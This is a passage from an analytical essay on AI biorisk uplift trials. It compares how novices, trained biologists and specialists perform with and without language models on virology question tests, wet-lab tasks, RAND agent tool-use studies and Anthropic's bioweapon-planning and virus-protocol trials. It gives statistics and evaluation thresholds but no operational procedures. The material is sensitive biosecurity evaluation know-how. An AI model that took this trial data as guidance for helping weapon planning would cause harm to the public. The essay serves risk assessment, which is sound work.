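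The low expert score in virology comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%. The novices answered 60 of the questions, so the two groups may not have faced equally hard ones.

The experts also had much less time, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question compared with up to 90 for novices. They could consult anything except a language model or a colleague. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores of novices with models rose as they worked, so some of their lead may have come from the extra time. The scores of novices without models hardly changed, on this test or most of the others. Extra searching did not make up for the lack of a model, at least over a few hours, so models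 may do more than save beginners time.

Chance could also account for the novices' lead. The study used two participants for each question. If one had models and the other did not, the virology score of 0.277 comes from about 60 answers, 17 of them right. Its standard error is then about 0.06, while the lead over the experts was 0.055. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the lead was 0.103 and the standard error about 0.08. The experts' lead in molecular biology was no more certain. Even with twice as many answers, all three gaps would be within two standard errors, before allowing for uncertainty in the experts' scores. The safer conclusion is that novices with models roughly matched unaided experts. The gain over novices without models is much better established, since their score of 0.051 would be about three right answers out of 60, compared with 17 for novices with models.

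The study's biggest omission is that no experts used models. It shows novices with models catching up with unaided experts, but it does not show that novices gain more from models than experts do. If "more" means the ratio of scores, the virology result was bound to favour the novices. Their score rose more than fivefold, while experts started at 0.222, so even a perfect score would have been only a four-and-a-half-fold improvement. In percentage points, the question remains open, because experts would have gained more than the novices' 23 points in virology if models had raised their score above 45%.

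That could well have happened under complementarity, because experts would improve on a model's answers and novices would make them worse. The study has a good deal of data on whether novices make the answers worse, but none on whether experts improve them.

### Why models did better alone

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models working alone scored 0.492, almost twice the 0.253 of novices using models. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. The gap has widened with newer models. Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. A SecureBio researcher said in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many biology tests were by then "pretty much saturated", meaning models were close to the highest score the tests could register.

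A novice who pasted each molecular biology question into a strong model and copied out the answer would therefore have beaten both the other novices and the experts. Most participants asked models for direct answers at some point, but 83% also tried to verify a model's output, and about half expressed doubt about which model to trust. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and they suggest that too little reliance may partly explain the shortfall.

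Checking an answer helps when the checker knows enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. These novices, using a search engine, got 5% of the virology questions and 10% of the pathogen questions right. If they check an answer that has an even chance of being right, they may well replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Having several models did not remove this difficulty. When two models contradicted each other, one participant had to go back to the web to decide between them.

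The gap also has more mundane explanations. Participants spread their messages over several models of varying strength and may not have known which were better. When the researchers ran a model alone, they gave it the whole question and told it to find every correct statement. Participants often split a question up or asked for background first, and one complained that a model looked for the best answers rather than all the possible ones. Scoring was all-or-nothing, so missing a single correct statement lost the mark. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists helping novices learn to get the most out of new models as an open problem for trials of this kind.

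Models alone did not outscore novices with models on every test. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 0.413, about the same as the average model's 0.411. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 0.278, ahead of the best model's 0.211, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin because the researchers used only 18 questions from the exam. A score of 0.278 corresponds to five right answers out of 18, so the lead amounts to about one question. The researchers also stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants had found exam questions posted in full online.

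Novices were poor judges of their own answers, with or without models. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, against roughly 35% for those with only the internet. The models made people more confident but also more accurate, and at the same level of stated confidence, people with models were somewhat more likely to be right. These results only partly support the worry of NSCEB's staff that chatbots would give amateurs false confidence.

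The novices' lack of expertise in the subject may explain much less of the gap between them and the models than complementarity would suggest, because copying the best model's answer takes no knowledge of biology. In molecular biology, copying would have raised the novices' score from 0.253 to about 0.49, well above the experts' 0.325. If this is right, practice with models could close most of the gap without any training in science. But the strategy depends on the task being a written question that is finished once it is answered. It may help much less in laboratory work, where *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no significant gain for novices.

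### RAND's test of better-informed prompts

An expert might still get more out of a model by telling it more. In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with seven models released between February and April 2026. They ran the models as *agents*, which can search the web, run code and work through many steps without supervision. The agents had to choose and operate biological tools, specialised programs that predict or design things such as proteins and usually take expertise to run. Some of these tools could also make an attack worse, which is a separate matter from who could attempt one. The researchers had in mind a partly trained user rather than a novice, someone with a background in the life sciences but no experience with the tools.

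In two case studies, the agents operated one tool that scores mutations in viral proteins and another that designs new proteins. Each case study used two target proteins. The researchers wrote three or four versions of each prompt to imitate users who knew progressively more. The shortest gave only the task and the minimum information needed. The next added advice on how to approach the task, and the longest added biological details, including, in one case, a full list of the parts of the protein that had to stay unchanged. Each model made ten attempts with each version, and no user stepped in during an attempt.

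Extra knowledge did not reliably help. It made no consistent difference with the mutation tool, and its effect with the design tool depended on the protein. For a harmless fluorescent protein, the most detailed prompts helped because they told agents how long the new protein should be, which removed one of their main errors. For a viral protein, agents did noticeably worse as the prompts became more detailed. Their most common mistake was to take all their data from one file and ignore a database that held the complete sequence, and they made it more often with the longer prompts. Lee and colleagues speculate that the added details drew the agents' attention to the wrong source. Two of the strongest models refused the viral protein task or ran into content filters, so this pattern comes from the other models.

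Lee and colleagues conclude that even people with deep biological knowledge may find it hard to predict what information will help an agent. This counts against one form of complementarity, in which experts gain more because they can write better instructions. It is much weaker evidence about the value of expertise overall, because a longer opening prompt imitates only what an expert would say at the start, not what the expert would notice later. With the shortest prompt, for example, GPT-5.5 often submitted proteins that did not begin with methionine, the usual first building block. The error was visible in the agent's output, and a biology undergraduate might well have caught it.

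Many of the failed attempts would have succeeded but for one mistake. Lee and colleagues think that a diligent person could have prevented many of these failures by asking follow-up questions, even without knowing the tool beforehand. If so, persistence would matter more than a biology degree, but this is a guess based on the agents' records. Nobody worked alongside the agents, and the report has no scores for people working without them, so it does not measure uplift for any kind of user.

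A separate test in the report gives some reason to think that knowledge still matters. The agents had to name a suitable program in answer to 32 questions that described what the program should do, such as generate a protein structure, and 29 that described what a researcher wanted to achieve. Most scored around 80% or higher on the first set, but many scores on the second were between about 30% and 70%, and the drop remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Someone who knows the field can often work out what kind of program a goal requires and so ask the easier question, while a novice may know only the goal. However, the researchers wrote the two sets separately, so the second may simply be harder. If knowing the field does help in this way, neither the Virology Capabilities Test nor OpenAI's trial could measure it, because specialists wrote the questions for both.

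## Laboratory trials with novices

Zhang and colleagues found large gains when novices used models to answer questions on a computer, but the novices did not have to carry out what they wrote. Few trials have tested beginners in a wet lab. In the largest, access to models did not significantly change how many participants finished the work. Researchers disagree about why, and the participants' notebooks suggest that lack of manual skill was only part of the reason.

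### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the newest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so refusals probably mattered less than in the planning trials of 2024.

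Most participants were undergraduates and half were studying a biological subject, so many of them knew some theory. But nearly all were beginners at laboratory work. Their median score was 3 or 4 on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as many times as they liked. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

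The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Together they served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. For safety, the researchers didn't let anyone carry a product from one task to the next. They also supplied the laboratory and everything in it, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

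### Few people finished

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

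The main result, in the last row, was that five people with only the internet completed the core tasks, compared with four people with models. One or two lucky participants could have reversed the order.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if models tripled them.

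Cell culture came closest to a significant gain, at 68.8% against 55.3% (*P* = 0.059). The test was one-sided, so it looked only for benefit, not harm, which makes significance easier to reach. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of 28. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and significant (*P* = 0.025). But unlike OpenAI in 2024, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after pipetting would have lowered the threshold for significance to 0.0125.

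The models seemed to make cell culture faster. People who had them succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts rather than four.

### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that novices with language models would succeed at a typical task 1.42 times as often as novices without them. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The same analysis gives an 86% chance that the effect is positive.

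The estimate for the full core sequence is 1.32, even though the raw ratio was only 0.79, because pooling lets the better results on other tasks raise it. Pooling is reasonable if models help similarly across tasks, but the cloning results give some reason to doubt that they do. Even the top of the interval, 2.35, would raise the internet-only group's 6.6% to about 16%, far short of the 40% the researchers had planned for. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

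The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the final step of cloning. The other 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead. How far each person got is a better measure, and for each task the researchers estimate an 81% to 96% chance that models helped people get further.

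Some of this progress came at the beginning, since more people with models started the tasks. To start, they had to choose an approach and identify the materials, which is mostly integration. Models seem to have helped novices get started, but not always to make the right choices. In the cloning task, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but both groups were about equally likely to request the right ones.

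### Experience, ability and use of the models

The researchers also checked whether the models' effect depended on who used them. They could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Prior biology experience did not significantly change the effect (*P* = 0.27).

The estimate suggests substitution, since the benefit of having models, measured as an odds ratio, shrank by about a third with each standard deviation of extra experience. But the confidence interval runs from a shrinkage of two-thirds to an increase of about a third, so the data are also compatible with complementarity. A standard deviation was less than 5 points on the 30-point survey, so the analysis compares people who had hardly used a pipette with people who had used one a little, and provides almost no evidence about experts.

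General ability mattered more clearly. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture (an odds ratio of 1.91). This moderate difference in reasoning ability went with about as large an advantage as having models did (a raw odds ratio of about 1.8). The models did not narrow the gap between stronger and weaker reasoners. RAND's planning trial had broadly similar results.

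Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did not do significantly better. About 40% never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a dish of cells might have helped a model troubleshoot. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and last weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

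OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests overstate what novices will gain because experts write the questions. They also think the participants may have needed more practice with the models. If so, a trial can understate what people will do with the same models a year later.

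### What went wrong in the cloning task

In the original analysis of the cloning task, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct products. It seemed that the models had told almost everyone what to use, and that 44 people had then failed at the lab work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND that revises this account. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The reanalysis used the participants' notebooks to determine what each had combined in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

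| People who requested materials and had models | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable plan | 4 | 31 |
| Workable plan, but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The success rate among people with a workable plan therefore rises from 21% to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues call this an upper limit, because people with a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who planned well may also have been more careful workers. In the most favourable case, all 60 would have started with a workable plan and 41% of them would have succeeded. That would be about 25 successes, or a third of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group.

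Participants had to choose the combination on a computer before they began the assembly. A trained biologist could have checked the proposed design on screen, while a novice had little choice but to try it. When an experiment fails, a beginner cannot easily tell whether the design or the pipetting was at fault. Wrong advice appears often in the transcripts. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

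These results fit complementarity. But the table counts wrong plans, not wrong advice, and some participants may have misread a good answer or asked a poor question. The table also covers only people with models, so it can't show that they planned worse than people using a search engine. The original finding that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates doesn't settle that comparison, because it used the lenient coding that the reanalysis corrected.

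Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle poorly worded prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. Both changes should help novices more than experts, and so reduce the disadvantage that complementarity predicts for novices. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that a new trial could find more uplift, but better advice may not lead to better results in the lab, since 17 of 29 people with workable plans did not succeed.

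### The Los Alamos pilot

The other published evidence is much more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. Over about three days, they tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1.

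On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the task, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, random assignment would produce a lead at least that large about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. The researchers report three in the internet-only group, although the second attempts they describe would bring that total to only two.

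Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word a prompt. This made sense in a pilot meant to find out how to run such studies, but the success rates don't show what either group could do without the specialists. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

The study's observations of how volunteers used the models are more useful than its totals. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT that could speak and process video. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers also found the video and audio distracting and went back to reading text. The later model seemed to avoid the red-button error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

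### Which kind of know-how is the barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, made an influential case for know-how as the main barrier in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. Drawing on the history of state and terrorist programmes, she argued that documents, materials and equipment were not enough. Experienced people and teams that had worked together held the necessary knowledge, which was hard to pass on and easy to lose. If this is right, a chatbot trained on every document would still lack much of the necessary knowledge.

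SecureBio scientists replied in October 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from holding a pipette to the judgement of a senior scientist, which makes it look like one very high wall. They separate the skills by how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
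| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that a lack of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, and say that the literature on tacit knowledge is often about this judgement. But they claim that the simplest route to harm does not require it. The two sides therefore agree on more than the title suggests, and disagree mainly about how much judgement a dangerous outcome requires. Outsiders will struggle to settle this, because a full public argument would have to describe the route.

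Jia and colleagues support their view of basic skills by citing how many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students, including high-schoolers, compete each year to engineer organisms. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them have teachers. The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had none. They spent at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work. In that time, more than half the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, a task that many people expected to depend on a mentor. But only 12% produced the virus, even with a stocked laboratory. The trial therefore supports SecureBio on the simplest skills, but Ouagrham-Gormley's argument may still hold for tasks that combine several skills.

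The largest gain in the trial was in cell culture, which depends on touch and sight. There was no gain in cloning, which needed the most work on paper, although one might expect a text-based assistant to be most useful for reasoning. Hong and colleagues explain that participants could get good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, while cloning required the models to analyse sequences, which they often did badly.

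A model can most readily supply know-how that published methods omit but manuals or forum posts contain. It cannot supply manual skill, which takes practice, though it may reduce the number of wasted attempts. Videos already do some of this, as the participants' preference for YouTube suggests. It is even harder for a model to supply what a team learns by working together, and neither trial tested this because all the participants worked alone.

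Expert judgement is the most important uncertain case, since models answer written troubleshooting questions so well. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested it with 20 decisions from real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. (LAB-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues used, is a different test.) AI agents received the records available at the time and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but met only about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

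Reilly and colleagues based the criteria on what one laboratory decided, and another good scientist might have disagreed, so a low score does not always mean a bad choice. Their most relevant finding for novices came from one-sentence hints, which showed that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. An expert working with an agent could provide such a hint, but a novice probably could not. Complementarity may last longer for decisions of this kind than for routine planning.

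OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, may lead to better evidence on routine work. It introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built on published figures can miss. Jia and colleagues say that skills such as recognising a common failure in such data take weeks or months to learn, so a model that did this reliably could save a novice a good deal of time.

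### What forecasters expected

The Active Site result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who estimated before the results were known how many novices in each group would complete the core tasks.

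| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups are uncertain. They mainly overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They expected almost a third of the internet-only group to succeed, more than four times the actual share, perhaps because they had forgotten how much they once had to learn. The superforecasters were closer, but they expected models to double the success rate.

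When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The survey defined such an outbreak, whether deliberate or accidental, as one that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change seems sensible, given how few participants finished the tasks and how many other obstacles an attacker would face.

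The forecasters also predicted that if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, 7% of the model group would succeed, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many of the cloning failures began with a wrong plan. Someone who gave that finding much weight would probably expect a higher figure, especially if newer models no longer make the same mistakes. Parry and colleagues also asked about a much larger effect, in which 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without. The median forecaster put the risk of an outbreak in that case at 0.7%.

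### The missing expert group

Hong and colleagues contrast their result with recent demonstrations in which AI systems sped up trained researchers' work, and suggest that expertise explains the difference. Expertise may be the reason, but those demonstrations also used different systems and tasks. No public wet-lab trial had included a group of experts by mid-2026, and none seems to have appeared by early November. In September, Chan and colleagues still relied on the Active Site trial for evidence about laboratory tasks. The lack of trials with experts matters more if, as some writers argue, gains among novices are a late sign of danger.

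Active Site has suggested extending its method to other skill levels, such as doctoral students. It could not give experts the same tasks, because most experienced cell biologists would pass the cell culture task without a model, so a model could hardly improve their results. A fair comparison needs problems that experts often fail, such as work outside their specialty or an experiment that has gone wrong for an unknown reason.

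Such problems are harder to grade. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote for METR in February 2026 that expert teams are also harder to recruit and that dual-use research needs closer oversight. He urged researchers to start piloting new designs immediately. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He considered money a smaller problem than the shortage of people who can run such a study, because adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. Trials are also much slower than model development, and developers released four new frontier models during this one.

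## Developers' trials with trained biologists

No public laboratory trial has measured how much a model helps experts, but AI companies have tested people with biology training on written work. They report the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic has published the longest series of these tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists only one trial, by Anthropic. The institute presumably left out older models, since OpenAI had published two trials in 2024.

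Anthropic runs these trials to decide whether a model has crossed the thresholds in the company's safety policy, not to find out whether novices or experts gain more. None of the trials had both novices and experts attempt the same task with and without the model.

### The planning trial for Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Its tests included one of its two-day trials in which participants plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with eight to ten people in each group. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

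The Future of Life Institute names the two firms that supplied the participants but doesn't give the participants' education. The trial counts as a novice trial mainly because Anthropic was worried about people with little training. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, people with Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. The groups were small, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

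A higher score did not necessarily mean a workable plan. Two months earlier, the company had reported that an older model helped novices a little, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes a similar judgement that Opus 4 and its smaller counterpart both made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". But that judgement seems to come from experts who probed the models, not from the trial.

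### Biologists writing a virology protocol

For a second series of trials, Anthropic recruited biologists who had doctorates but no background in biological weapons or in defending against them. It asked them to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus. The virus was difficult, but scientists had already published the method. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which included 18 critical points where an error would ruin the procedure.

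Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored an average of 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the internet-only average. The equivalent ratios were 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Errors at the critical points also became less common, though not with every new model:

| Model the biologists used | Time allowed | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not stated | 9.6 |
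| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | 4.3 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had set two results that would count as an important sign of growing capability: a ratio above 2 between the average scores of the group with the model and the internet-only group, and an average below 4.5 critical failures. The ratio was 1.97. Since the group with the model scored 0.668, the internet-only average must have been about 0.339, and an average of 0.334 would have brought the ratio to 2. The internet-only group had 11 members, so the ratio would have reached 2 if one of them had scored 0.06 lower. The extra time also mattered, because it raised the scores of both groups.

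Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos Preview in April 2026 with 28 biologists. Six used only the internet, ten used Opus 4.6 and twelve used Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but nobody produced a complete one. The best protocol had two critical failures, and only two people wrote protocols with fewer than four.

By then Anthropic had changed its standard and would treat the result as notable only if the average fell below 1.8 critical failures. The actual average of 4.3 did not qualify, though it would have under the 2025 standard of 4.5. The change is defensible, since a protocol with four fatal errors is useless and Anthropic had warned that its first thresholds were very conservative and might move. Still, reporting only that the model fell short of the threshold in both trials would hide the change.

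The Mythos Preview trial also included five runs in which the model worked as an agent without a human user. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used the model. If complementarity held strongly, the biologists should have improved on the model's own work. The best one or two did better than any of the agent's runs, but for most there is no sign that a doctorate added much. The comparison is limited because there were only five agent runs and the agent had some extra tools. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models they used, so training may at least have kept the biologists from making the answers worse.

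### Plans for a catastrophe

Anthropic also ran a trial with a task that, unlike the one in the protocol trial, had no correct answer in the literature. Ten biologists with doctorates, again with no weapons background, had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Several outside experts graded each plan. They judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and that the results were much like those from earlier models. In several cases, the participant had started from an idea that could not work, and the model had elaborated on it without pointing out the flaw. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group with only internet access, so the trial does not measure uplift.

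Specialists seemed to do better with the same model. Over a dozen experts in virology or in defence against chemical and biological weapons tried similar scenarios, and most produced plans they thought had only narrow gaps. Expertise may make the model more useful, but there are two other possible explanations. The specialists judged their own plans, whereas outsiders judged the biologists' plans, and the specialists might have written good plans without the model. Because Anthropic assumes that experts can already find credible routes to catastrophe, it relies more on their ratings of how much the model helped. The median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning the model saved meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

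In June 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models, much like RAND's mixed teams. Anthropic's teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquiring and producing an agent. Graders who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in every one. Again, no teams worked without the model for comparison, and the teams estimated the uplift themselves.

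In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5 and a comparison group of three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but gives no scores and does not say whether it means statistically significant. Participants said the model had substituted for expertise they lacked. Their plans were plausible on paper, but relied on untested physical assumptions and left problems of scale unsolved.

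In the same card, the company writes that the model's performance rose with the user's scientific expertise, but also that non-experts benefited. These can both be true, because the first statement compares people who all had the model, while the second compares people who had it with people who did not. Experts may do better with a model because they started at a higher level, even if the model adds more for non-experts.

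The biologists in the Opus 4.5 trial appear as "PhD-level experts", but the scientists with doctorates in the Mythos 5 trials appear as "non-experts" because they did not specialise in weapons. Sorting the trials by these labels would put similar people on opposite sides of the comparison between novices and experts.

### Generalists and specialists on the same task

Anthropic came closer to comparing levels of expertise directly in a harmless exercise for Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a partner who was expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease, and independent experts graded the results.

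Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest evidence that the model might replace rare expertise. But if expertise made no difference and the six pairs finished in random order, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every pair used the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but nobody tested this.

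Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialists and three generalists. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise concluded that generalists largely closed the gap, while specialists kept a modest edge by noticing technical details, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

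The two exercises suggest that a trained biologist with a strong model can do written work close to that of a specialist in a neighbouring field. That would mean the model can substitute for some specialist knowledge, but the people compared all had doctorates, so the exercises provide no evidence that someone without scientific training could do the same. The expert partners may also have supplied part of the gain.

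### Expertise that does not match the task

An earlier study found no benefit from using a model for biologists working outside their own field. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Kevin Esvelt (2025), who also worked on the MIT classroom exercise, asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. None of the biologists had studied them. Those who used a model did slightly worse than the baseline without one, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the model made their predictions worse. The model may have failed to help because its false answers misled many of the participants.

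The trained biologists had plenty of expertise, but not the kind needed to catch the errors. General training in biology helps someone understand an answer and ask a precise question, but judging whether a specific claim about an unfamiliar organism is true takes knowledge of that organism or its close relatives. A biologist from another field may be little better than a novice at judging such claims, and may trust a technical-sounding answer more because they can follow it.

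Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently told Anthropic that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to recognise errors outside one's own field. The warning applies to every trial in which participants rate their own uplift. If people notice fewer mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, they will report more help there, even if the help is worse.

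Esvelt's result does not necessarily conflict with the crop exercises, which used different models and a different task. Plant disease has a large literature, and reviewers of Anthropic's models have repeatedly described them as strong at combining published work and weak at producing new ideas. Esvelt chose a new threat, so a model had less published work to draw on and had to invent more. Biologists working outside their specialty may therefore gain a good deal from a model, but mainly when the answer has already been published.

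Evidence from Mythos 5.1 also suggests that checking the model's answers still matters with newer models. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. For the first time, the company also asked its own STEM fellows to attempt the same kind of design as the experts. The fellows said they needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions. Their plans were only marginally feasible, with large gaps in protocols and operational planning, whereas the experts rated their own scenarios as largely feasible.

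### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

Comparing a novice ratio with an expert one does not settle whether AI answers help novices more, because the ratio depends on the rubric as well as on the people. This is true even for the planning and virology trials, which both included Opus 4.

The ratio between scores with and without a model depends partly on how many easy points the rubric contains. If a group scores 30 out of 100 without a model and 60 with it, the gain is twofold. Adding 20 easy points that everyone gets would change the scores to 50 and 80 out of 120 and shrink the gain to 1.6-fold, even though the model helped just as much. Rubrics for acquiring a weapon and for writing a virology protocol will contain different proportions of easy points. The starting score also limits the ratio. Biologists with only the internet averaged about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial, so even perfect protocols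 would have produced a ratio of just under 3.

The ratios also don't measure how much closer people came to a working protocol. To illustrate, suppose each of the 18 critical points carries the same independent risk of failure. People who averaged 8.4 failures, as the biologists with Opus 4 did, would write a protocol with no failures about once in 76,000 attempts. People who averaged 4.3, as those with Mythos Preview did, would do so about once in 140. Halving the failures would raise the chance of success more than 500-fold but leave it below 1%. These are not estimates of anyone's chances, because real errors cluster and people differ.

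To show whether novices or experts gain more, a trial would need both to do the same task under the same conditions, each with a comparison group. OpenAI's 2024 trial came close, but it gave novices and experts different versions of the model.

### How much weight the trials can bear

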